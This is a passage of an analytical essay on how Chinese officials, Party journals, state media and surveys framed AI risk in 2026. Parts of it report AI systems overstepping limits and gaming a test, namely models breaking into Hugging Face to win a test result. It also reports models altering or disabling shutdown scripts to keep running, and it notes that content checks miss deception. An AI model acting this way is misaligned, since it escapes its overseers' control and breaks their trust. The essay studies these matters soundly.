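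Some writers also followed the official wording closely. A commentary of 1 October by the state-run website China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), repeated the terms of the summit agreement and Xi's warning that the two countries should not guard against each other. The dangers it listed were disinformation, loss of privacy, algorithmic bias and malicious use. This habit predated the summit. In July, the Global Times editorial *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) centred on Xi's four proposals at a Shanghai conference, including that AI should be "secure and controllable".

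Other evidence suggests that these arguments developed partly independently of the summits. Fu Ying had made the case for cooperation nineteen months before the Washington summit. A *China Daily* commentary of 10 August, which Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) reproduces, had already called for turning competition into cooperation. On 3 September the same centre posted a Chinese version of Xiao's case for practical safety work. Xiao saw a consensus forming among the people who build the technology, because the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai had begun to speak publicly about AGI and safety evaluation, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had. These writers knew that official talks were coming, so their articles aren't wholly independent of diplomacy, but they wrote before the meeting and couldn't have been repeating its results.

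The October texts also raise dangers beyond those in the official account. Xi spoke of misuse and human control, while the state broadcaster discussed an AI takeover and *China Daily* described systems that nobody had anticipated. If the only aim had been to support the summit, a list like China Economic Net's would have been enough.

Events in the United States probably explain much of this difference. In the months before October, there were break-ins by AI agents, resignations and a public argument among the companies themselves. The *Global Times* had already made its concession about loss of control on 13 September, while attacking Amodei, when it was plainly not trying to be friendly to Washington.

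Diplomacy therefore explains the timing and the warmer tone better than it explains the new attention to autonomous systems. But that attention had not yet led to demands on China's own industry. The GT Voice column, the *China Daily* editorial of 8 October and the broadcaster's programme all criticise American companies or how Washington regulates them. None of them calls for Chinese laboratories to accept outside tests or report incidents, though the channel they praise can't work unless Chinese laboratories report incidents too.

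## Chen Yixin and Qiushi on social stability and human survival, September–November 2026

Two texts from autumn 2026 carry more authority than October's newspaper and broadcast articles on autonomous systems, and their writers disagreed about which danger matters most. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six dangers from AI that leaves out human extinction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party journal *Qiushi* published a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

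### Chen Yixin's six dangers

Chen runs the ministry in charge of China's intelligence services and secret police, and he signed his essay as minister, so it carries the ministry's authority. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) prints the opening, in which Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry between great powers.

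Chen's essay came out a day after Amodei's plan to slow AI, and on the same day as the *Global Times* commentary that attacked the plan but admitted that loss of control is a problem for all humanity. Chen probably wasn't replying to Amodei, since a minister could hardly write and clear a long essay overnight, and none of the six dangers he describes concerns a slowdown. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial website, lists the dangers in Chen's order.

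| Order | Danger | Chen's examples | Whom or what Chen blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Deepfakes, invented rumours, automated social media accounts | "Hostile forces" |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Models that find software flaws in bulk and link them into an attack | Some countries and organisations |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | AI profiling by foreign spies; secrets typed into foreign chatbots | Foreign intelligence agencies; careless Chinese users |
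| 4 | Technology monopoly | Trade blacklists, technical controls, closed models | Countries with a lead in AI |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | Laws that lag behind the technology |
| 6 | Warfare | AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | A change in how armies fight |

On the first danger, Chen cites the more than 500 million people in China who were using AI products by June 2026. He argues that anyone who wants to stir up hostility can now produce persuasive falsehoods cheaply and in bulk. He calls this public opinion warfare and cognitive warfare against China, and says it directly threatens the country's political system, institutions and ideology.

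Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist on Asian technology, pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction, and summarised his top concern as social stability. That summary is a little loose, because Chen's first heading is political security, which includes the Communist Party's hold on government, as Cowhig explains in the introduction to his translation. Biased algorithms and public distrust, which are closer to what English readers would call social problems, come fifth. Thorbecke also merges Chen's second and third dangers, which are attacks on infrastructure and the theft of information.

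Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) has a more accurate headline. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), in the English-language state newspaper China Daily, has a milder emphasis. It leads with Chen's remedy, a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, and puts the complaint about outdated laws in its subheading.

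The order of Chen's list follows Party doctrine, since he tells readers to apply Xi's "holistic" approach to national security, in which political security is the foundation of everything else. War comes last, which would be unlikely if he had ranked the dangers by how many people might die.

The list also suits the ministry's work of finding enemies, since a system that escapes control by accident has no enemy behind it. A year earlier Dong Ting, a researcher at Fu Ying's centre, had argued in *China Daily* that defining the risks of AI had become a new field of international competition. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* (2025), Dong wrote that countries and companies each promote the account of risk that serves their interests. Departments within one government may do the same.

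The day after its journal printed Chen's essay, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the framework concentrates on AI agents and robots and identifies loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance and has no legal force, but it is evidence against reading Chen's essay as a sign that Beijing worries about rumours and ignores runaway machines.

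### American conduct in Chen's list

Chen blames the United States for some of the dangers. He cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI has transformed hacking, though, as Martin notes, he doesn't allege that anyone has used either model against China. He also doesn't discuss China's own offensive cyber operations. On technology monopoly, he repeats the familiar charge of containment, accusing unnamed countries of claiming to restrict exports "to safeguard national security" when their purpose is to stay ahead. But he also blames Chinese users who give sensitive data to foreign chatbots, and warns that outsiders could take over open-source agents such as "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw.

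The second and fourth dangers Chen lists call for opposite policies. He complains that leading countries build closed AI ecosystems, and he fears what their best models could do to Chinese infrastructure. If Anthropic published the parameters of Claude Mythos, it would open one of those ecosystems but also help the hackers he fears, the problem Bengio had raised with Fu Ying in Paris. Chen does not say which danger should take priority.

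In July, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), Xi objected to governments that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. Chen repeats this objection in his fourth danger. Yet his own list treats algorithmic bias and the misuse of personal data as matters for a minister of state security, which is also a very broad use of the concept. He could answer that China's rules mostly bind people in China, while American export controls bind everybody else. That difference is real, but it concerns who bears the burden, and both countries still stretch the concept.

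Chen's views on sovereignty are conventional. In Cowhig's translation, he calls for self-reliance, for mobilising resources across the whole country, and for treating security as the baseline for innovation. He presents AI abroad as an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. On this view, dependence on foreign technology is a safety problem in itself, because a foreign supplier can spy on its users or cut them off.

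### The warning in Qiushi

*Qiushi* went much further two months later. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down.

The first step rests on the familiar worry that AI may improve faster than people can check it, passing a flaw in one system's goals on to the next. The second depends on how capable the system is. Engineers can switch off a weak system with the wrong goals, but a very strong one may be able to stop them.

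*Qiushi*'s website had already published part of this reasoning. On 24 July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it ran a commentary under the name Zhong Yan (2026), titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). The commentary compared the models to an exam candidate who breaks out of the hall and ransacks the teacher's office for the answers. It then retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI takes more and more of the world's materials, land and energy until the planet is dead and covered in paperclips. It feels no malice and removes people's objections as it would any other obstacle.

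Zhong Yan concluded from this that an AI system may do something unsafe even if every individual instruction people give it is safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. Zhong Yan cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI gets completely out of control and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines, and sided with those who consider the risk real.

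Zhong Yan also blamed Washington, arguing that American policy leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, so the technology may well go badly wrong. Zhong Yan offered the Hugging Face attack as proof, and thought the European Union had erred in the other direction. The attack did start at an American company, which had loosened its models' safety restrictions for the test. But Chinese developers' own safety record was poor. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to mid-September, apparently by Chinese developers, of which only 3.6% came with a published safety report.

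The November warning, as jacquesthibs summarises it, attributes the danger to the AI system's goals. That explanation would apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou as well as one in San Francisco, which makes it harder for a Chinese official to blame catastrophe on American recklessness, even if *Qiushi*'s other writers did so.

### "Explosion" or "burst"

The *Qiushi* article uses the term 智能爆发, which, according to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take more loosely as an "intelligence burst". Chinese writers usually call the technical idea of an intelligence explosion 智能爆炸, where 爆炸 means an explosion like a bomb's. 爆发 can also describe an eruption, an epidemic or a sudden surge in sales.

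The two readings differ over what drives the progress. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own improvement, whereas a burst could be any period of rapid advance, including one that human researchers produce with more money and chips. Officials should care about the difference because it affects how much time they have to respond. Suppose the next generation of AI takes a year to build. If every later generation also takes a year, ten generations take ten years, and regulators have a year to examine each. If each generation instead halves the time needed to build the next, all ten arrive in just under two years, the last five in about three weeks. Real progress wouldn't follow this pattern for long, because experiments take time and chip production is limited. But a three-month safety review that could work well at the steady pace could be useless at the accelerating one.

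The forecast is weaker in the looser translation, but under either translation *Qiushi* warned Party officials that AI might acquire goals people didn't intend and that human survival could be at stake.

The difference between a burst and an explosion matters more for what the article leaves out, a call to slow down. A writer who expects a burst can reasonably ask for better rules without a slowdown, since the rules may keep pace, but that position is harder to defend for someone who expects an explosion. Xi had set the official line in July, when he said that AI should run like a fine horse, both fast and steady. Two days later, *Qiushi*'s website commentary *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) explained that stability without speed is stagnation, and speed without stability is reckless. Under that formula, a writer can ask for stricter rules, but asking for AI development to slow down comes close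 to contradicting Xi.

### Chinese sceptics

The *Qiushi* warning went against a good deal of earlier Chinese commentary, some of it from the same publisher. In mid-July the journal ran a piece by Wen Ping, a pen name used for commentaries, titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), or "Let technology forever remain a tool of humans". A month earlier, its sister magazine *Red Flag Manuscript* had printed a fuller statement of the same view, Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), which argued that AI is neither a mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. Yang called the panic about machines replacing humans a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang made the Marxist argument that AI is a new instrument of production, made from past human labour, and has no consciousness, moral responsibility or values of its own.

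Yang may be right about consciousness, but the argument for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on AI being conscious. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a good result on a test, which required no inner life. The machine in Zhong Yan's paperclip story likewise does harm by pursuing a goal. Yang's argument is more effective against people who imagine a machine that comes to hate its makers.

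Yu Yongjie (2026) raised a different objection in *Beijing Youth Daily* on 21 September, during the alarm over the Anthropic resignation. In *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people to fear most are those holding the 'deadly weapon'"), Yu argued that disasters come from people, and that none of the countless technologies humans have invented has yet brought doomsday. Yu granted that some models had escaped their restrictions in experiments, but asked who had set the direction of the research and who would decide whether to release such systems. Yu claimed that nobody restrains the American companies because capital controls the government. Chinese people are calmer, in Yu's view, because they trust a strong state to correct any force that harms society.

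Yu is persuasive on responsibility, since executives did choose to build and test these models. The historical argument is weaker because it compares machines that choose their own next step with ploughs and nuclear reactors, which never did. A strong state also has to find out about a problem before it can correct it. Yu still wrote that nobody could lightly call the fear groundless.

Some executives at Chinese AI companies raise another kind of doubt by treating self-improvement as an engineering goal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in human-level AI but not yet in systems far beyond it. Someone who believes this could accept the first half of the *Qiushi* warning and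 find the second half far-fetched, since a machine about as capable as a person is much less likely to threaten the species. Still, according to Thorbecke, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

### A change of policy?

Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, said the article contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs reports this judgement but cautions that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Both readings can be right, because the Party's main theoretical journal can publish something new before any ministry has decided to act on it.

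Sheehan's comparison holds only if it excludes interviews with scientists. Early in 2026, 人民日报 (2026), the Chinese-language *People's Daily*, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Zeng said that the current method of teaching models human values, in which people rate the models' answers, would very likely fail with such a system. He wanted an international body with power to enforce safety rules. He said it would be better to slow down slightly and build solid foundations than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible danger. The interviewer, a commentator at the newspaper, complained that some developed countries had their foot flat on the accelerator. China Daily published an English version in February, *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

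Zeng's language was about as strong as *Qiushi*'s, and he also called for a slowdown, which *Qiushi* did not. But he was speaking for himself, and a newspaper can print a scientist's fears without endorsing them. The interview also came before Amodei's September plan. After the *Global Times* presented a slowdown as an American scheme to hold China back, a Party journal probably had more reason to avoid the idea.

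*Qiushi*'s warning doesn't seem to have led to a new policy. On 1 December its website reposted *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article by Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. The article listed loss of control alongside deepfakes, data misuse and models that make things up, and mentioned neither human survival nor a slower pace. A provincial academic doesn't set national policy, but the article's tone suggests that other writers didn't feel obliged to repeat the warning.

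Policy on loss of control had begun to change before November. The framework that named the risk dates from September, and Thorbecke reports that officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life of an AI system. Companies were also addressing the risk. DeepSeek paid an outside evaluator to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Tencent published an 81-page safety document that included independent tests. *Qiushi* added an explicit statement of the possible consequences of losing control. Thorbecke also writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. The evidence for that claim is thin if it rests on the foreign ministry's ambiguous September remark about fearmongering.

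### Protecting the Party and controlling the machines

*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. That need could make Beijing more careful about runaway systems. Thorbecke argues that a government so attached to control has little reason to leave autonomous machines unchecked if they might weaken it. An AI that threatened human survival would also threaten the Party, so Chen and the *Qiushi* writer needn't disagree about the final aim.

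But they would need different safeguards. Chen's first danger comes from people who use AI to produce forbidden or false material, and a censor can catch much of it by checking what a model writes. Those checks don't show whether the model would deceive its developers or resist being switched off. An agent of the kind Zhong Yan described could pass them all and still do something disastrous.

Martin notes that China already requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch. A review at that stage makes sense for catching a chatbot that spreads rumours, but it comes too late for a system that causes harm during testing. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released.

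Zhang Hongshi's proposals come closer to covering both problems. Zhang wants safety requirements at every stage from research to retirement, with close monitoring of high-risk systems, records that investigators can audit, and people ready to take over when a system fails. Companies would have to build safety assessment into their research. The October editorials had avoided placing such demands on Chinese laboratories, but Zhang doesn't say who would inspect a model that a company keeps for its own use.

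Zhang also wants countries to share information about risks, on the condition that China safeguards its national security and development interests. This condition resembles the "core interests" in the fuller record of Fu Ying's Paris remarks. A state security ministry could invoke it to keep the most serious incidents secret.

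## How far these articles show what officials and the public think

Chen Yixin wrote as a minister and *Qiushi* is the Party's journal, so both texts have some official standing. Most of the other writers were academics, columnists or retired officials whose articles an editor chose to print. Their articles can't show how many Chinese officials, specialists or ordinary people agree with them, and little research exists that could show this.

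### Counting what newspapers print

A content analysis is the obvious way to compare how often newspapers mention catastrophic AI risk and containment. Researchers would collect every article on AI that a newspaper ran over a set period, have two people independently mark which ones mention human extinction and which mention chip controls, and check how often their marks agree. Nobody seems to have published one for Chinese or Hong Kong newspapers.

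The existing studies measure other things. *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics* (Zhu and Zhong, 2024) used articles on People's Daily Online to track the government's interest in AI. A Party newspaper's website is a reasonable source for that, but attention doesn't measure worry, because a government may also pay more attention to a technology it hopes to gain from. *Reprezentatsiya iskusstvennogo intellekta v regionalnykh SMI Kitaya*, a Russian-language study of Chinese regional media, cites a 2022 article by Zeng, Chan and Schäfer on public discussion of AI on People's Daily Online and the messaging app WeChat. Both studies of People's Daily Online appeared before DeepSeek released R1, and so before most of the dispute described here.

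Ordinary Chinese reporting on AI also covers subjects other than the United States. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. Anyone who judged Chinese coverage of AI by the opinion articles answering the American race narrative would probably overestimate how much of it concerns the United States.

### What surveys ask

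Opinion surveys are easier to find, and they mostly show optimism. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned students at China's two leading universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* quotes figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers nine countries, including China. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gives a figure from an unnamed survey. Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, does the same in the *South China Morning Post* column *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*

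| Source | Chinese respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 students, April 2024 | Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80% agreed |
| Asterisk, quoting Stanford | National figure, 2026 report | Is AI more beneficial than harmful? | More than 85% said yes; under 45% in the United States |
| Xinhua | Unnamed survey, 2026 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% said yes |
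| *Beyond Killer Robots* | About 865 people | Agreement with statements about benefits and about risks, from 1 to 7 | Benefits 5.24; risks 4.56 |
| Wei | More than 7,000 people, unnamed survey | Which risks of AI concern people? | 45.79% chose the loss of personal abilities through overuse, the top answer |

These majorities don't show that the Chinese public dismisses extreme risk, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. The student survey is more useful because it asked about particular dangers. According to the *Survey*, students worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk, which ranked above political tension. Of the students, 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and about 26% thought it would be safe regardless.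 But the students were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI, and they came from two elite universities, so their views are weak evidence of what the country thinks.

Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Chinese respondents gave an average of 5.49 out of 7 to the statement that machines must never decide over human life and death without human control. When asked how appropriate various uses were, they gave an average of 4.98 to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The midpoint of both scales is 4, so on average they supported both the principle and a weapon that seems to break it. Some respondents may tend to agree with any survey statement, or may not have thought of enemy units as people.

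Asterisk adds that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that optimism and fear can look the same from outside. A clerk who learns to use AI for fear of losing their job would look like an enthusiast in usage figures. Li and Li (2024), in *Types and evolution of public risk perception of Artificial Intelligence*, note that most research on how the public sees AI risk uses limited samples.

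There seems to be no representative survey of Chinese specialists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three scientists' remarks over several years and finds that they engage with both immediate and future risks, though some of their views are unclear. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more statements, including Xi's remarks in July about preventing loss of control. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and it chose statements it found encouraging. The collection shows that such views exist at a high level but not how common they are. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

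### Censorship, Hong Kong's security law and the choice of language

On the mainland, the Communist Party appoints senior editors, and its propaganda departments tell them what to emphasise and what to avoid. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, describes a *People's Daily* front page on AI with a headline about Xi's concern and its results. Lingua Sinica calls the newspaper constrained and stresses its reliance on consensus. Several people have therefore probably approved any new argument that appears in such a paper, but an argument may be missing only because nobody approved it.

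The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that officials may be silencing pessimists about AI and that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes. If so, Chinese media understate how worried people are. Censorship could affect surveys too, because people who seldom read about AI accidents have less reason to fear them. But *People's Daily* itself interviewed Zeng Yi about irreversible danger, so extreme risk is not a forbidden subject. Attacking Anthropic is safer for a mainland writer than attacking a Chinese regulator, so the lack of demands on Chinese laboratories in October's articles is weak evidence that their writers thought none were needed.

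Hong Kong's press was much freer before 2020. The national security law that Beijing imposed that year punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life imprisonment. *Apple Daily*, the city's main pro-democracy newspaper, closed in June 2021 after police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its assets. The online outlet *Stand News* closed that December after a police raid.

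The *South China Morning Post* still printed Barten's proposal for international tests that could stop a Chinese AI project. But the law also covers asking a foreign government to impose sanctions on China, so a Hong Kong writer who urged Washington to tighten chip controls might be taking a legal risk. None of the newspaper's articles described earlier defends those controls. This may be because writers and editors are cautious, because they sincerely oppose the controls, or because the newspaper's owner needs the chips.

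The third distortion comes from language, because state outlets write their English pages for foreigners. In an English article, China Daily quoted an expert named Hong, who said that a new set of Chinese AI safety guidelines showed "openness and willingness to cooperate". Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, probably the same person, also explained the guidelines in Chinese, calling the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes and mentioning AI developing uncontrollable behaviour (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Here the stronger warning was in Chinese, the reverse of what one would expect if officials raised such risks only to impress foreigners, though one pair of quotations can't establish a pattern.

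### An American voice in China Daily

State outlets also publish foreigners. Castro (2025), vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wrote *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* for *China Daily*. Castro calls the competition for technological leadership "natural and healthy" and wants cooperation only on dangers that cross borders. On this view, a faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen is China's problem, but a model that helps someone design a biological weapon endangers everyone.

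Castro proposes that researchers in both countries keep a shared record of AI incidents and jointly test advanced models for ways they could be misused. The precedent is Cold War cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material. Castro says none of this requires trust. That is true of the shared record but doubtful for joint testing, because a tester who finds a way around a rival model's safeguards has learned how to attack it.

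The *China Daily* article never mentions export controls and carries a note that its views may not be the newspaper's. It shows that in November 2025 the editors were willing to print a case for safety cooperation that included no demands on Washington about chips. But the article was also useful to the newspaper because an American was supporting its general message, and an American case for tighter controls would have been much less welcome. Articles by foreign contributors are therefore better evidence of what the editors find useful than of what Americans think.

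Chinese institutions also place articles abroad. *A proposed solution for global AI governance* is a letter to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, from Ding Jie, who works at a Chinese state research institute. Ding praises China's approach and criticises countries that put up technological barriers or suspend their own work on advanced models "at will". Ding cites Mazu, a system used in 30 countries, as an example of Chinese risk control, but Mazu uses AI to warn of dangerous weather and does not control dangerous AI.

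### The objection that talk is cheap

An American official could believe that Chinese writers are sincere and still give their articles little weight. The official could see them as what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that sending doesn't harm or bind the sender. In the stag hunt worked out for Babic and Wong's argument, a country that races does better if its rival cooperates, so even a country that has decided to race gains by promising to cooperate. Beijing has another reason to promise this, because Washington might loosen its chip controls if it became friendlier.

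Suppose the official thinks there is an even chance that Beijing would accept real limits on AI. If a sincere government and an insincere one are equally likely to publish friendly articles, reading one should leave the estimate at 50%. Now suppose a sincere government has a 60% chance of making its laboratories accept outside tests, and an insincere one has a 20% chance. Seeing the tests should raise the estimate to 75%. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

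The objection means that a government's actions are better evidence of what officials think than opinion articles are. The writers may still be sincere, since a government can want both more chips and fewer accidents.

### Frameworks, rules and laboratories

The guidelines Hong explained are the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer write that it calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation. For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that criminals could turn open-weight models into malicious ones. It proposes little more than better assessment to address the open-weight problem.

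The framework is nonbinding guidance, but Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese. Although the regulator published an English translation, it released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. The first version had come out in September 2024, and in January 2025 the standards committee released a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. This is evidence against the objection that the framework is meant only to win concessions from Washington, because such a text would not need follow-up work by Chinese standards bodies.

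Version 2.0 already covered loss of control, though some commentary treats it as an addition in the next version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The new version does go further. Its preface says that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people should watch whether it will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. It lists human survival among the things regulators should protect. It also describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, which is one way one-click control can fail. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued version 3.0 in Jinan, again at the annual cybersecurity week.

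Yet TC260 also puts innovation first, and it lists export controls as a safety risk, saying that certain countries are "maliciously" cutting the global AI supply chain. A sudden loss of chips or software could disrupt a hospital or a power grid. But listing export controls as a safety risk also lets Chinese negotiators raise them whenever the subject is AI safety, as the sceptical American official suspects they want to do.

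Binding rules have a different emphasis from the frameworks. Sheehan and Singer find that the main reason for them has been to control politically sensitive content, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have mattered less. Rules on labelling AI-generated material are in effect, as is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its translators at Georgetown University consider it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. The planned AI law could close the gap between the frameworks and the binding rules, depending on what it requires laboratories to do before they release models.

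Companies have lately done more than the rules seem to demand. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and that Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its parameters in stages. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control. Moonshot's decision is the most informative of these because the company gave up something customers might have paid for. Alibaba's choice to keep its strongest model closed is harder to interpret, since a closed model is also easier to charge for. These steps are all recent, and few earlier releases came with a published safety report.

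### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes WAICO's terms. It covers only civilian AI. It will match members that need AI with members that supply it, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source development. One of its four purposes is to deal with AI risks together, but none of the functions Magliveras lists would let it inspect a laboratory, limit computing power or stop a dangerous model. Barten's treaty would have given safety institutes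 the power to stop such a model.

The voting rules create a small risk that China could be outvoted. Members decide by consensus if they can and otherwise by two thirds of those voting, and Magliveras mentions no veto. If all 29 founders join, a meeting needs at least 20 of them, and at a meeting of 20, 14 members could outvote the other six, including China. (Magliveras puts the number at 13.) The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it, so the organisation could also start very small.

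Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt binding rules and that its promoters are aiming more at Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America than at the West. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's internet regulator would keep its own domestic system and leave diplomacy to WAICO. WAICO could therefore help China sell AI and shape standards without changing how Chinese laboratories test their models. Its stated aim of a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI also suits the campaign against export controls. The domestic frameworks are stronger evidence than WAICO that Beijing would accept limits on its most capable systems.

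### American race talk under the same test

A company also loses nothing by saying that America must win, and it may gain public money, energy projects and lighter regulation. OpenAI and Scale AI asked for such benefits in the same documents where they used race language. A company that expected a long, ordinary commercial rivalry would have had the same reason to write those documents.

American conduct is also mixed evidence of what officials believe. The chip controls cost American companies sales in China, which suggests that Biden's officials believed in the danger they described. Allowing H200 sales to China in return for a 25% fee is hard to reconcile with the belief that the next few years will decide the contest permanently, though it fits David Sacks's idea of winning by spreading American technology. On safety, Sheehan and Singer compare China's framework to the American government's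 AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. They think China is likely to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster but is behind the United States in testing the most capable models.

Thorbecke describes a favourite American argument, that the country can't slow down AI development because China won't. People who sincerely believe this should become more willing to slow down as Chinese laboratories accept outside tests and hold back dangerous abilities. If Chinese companies do more of this and the same Americans still want to move just as fast, they probably had another reason for making the argument.
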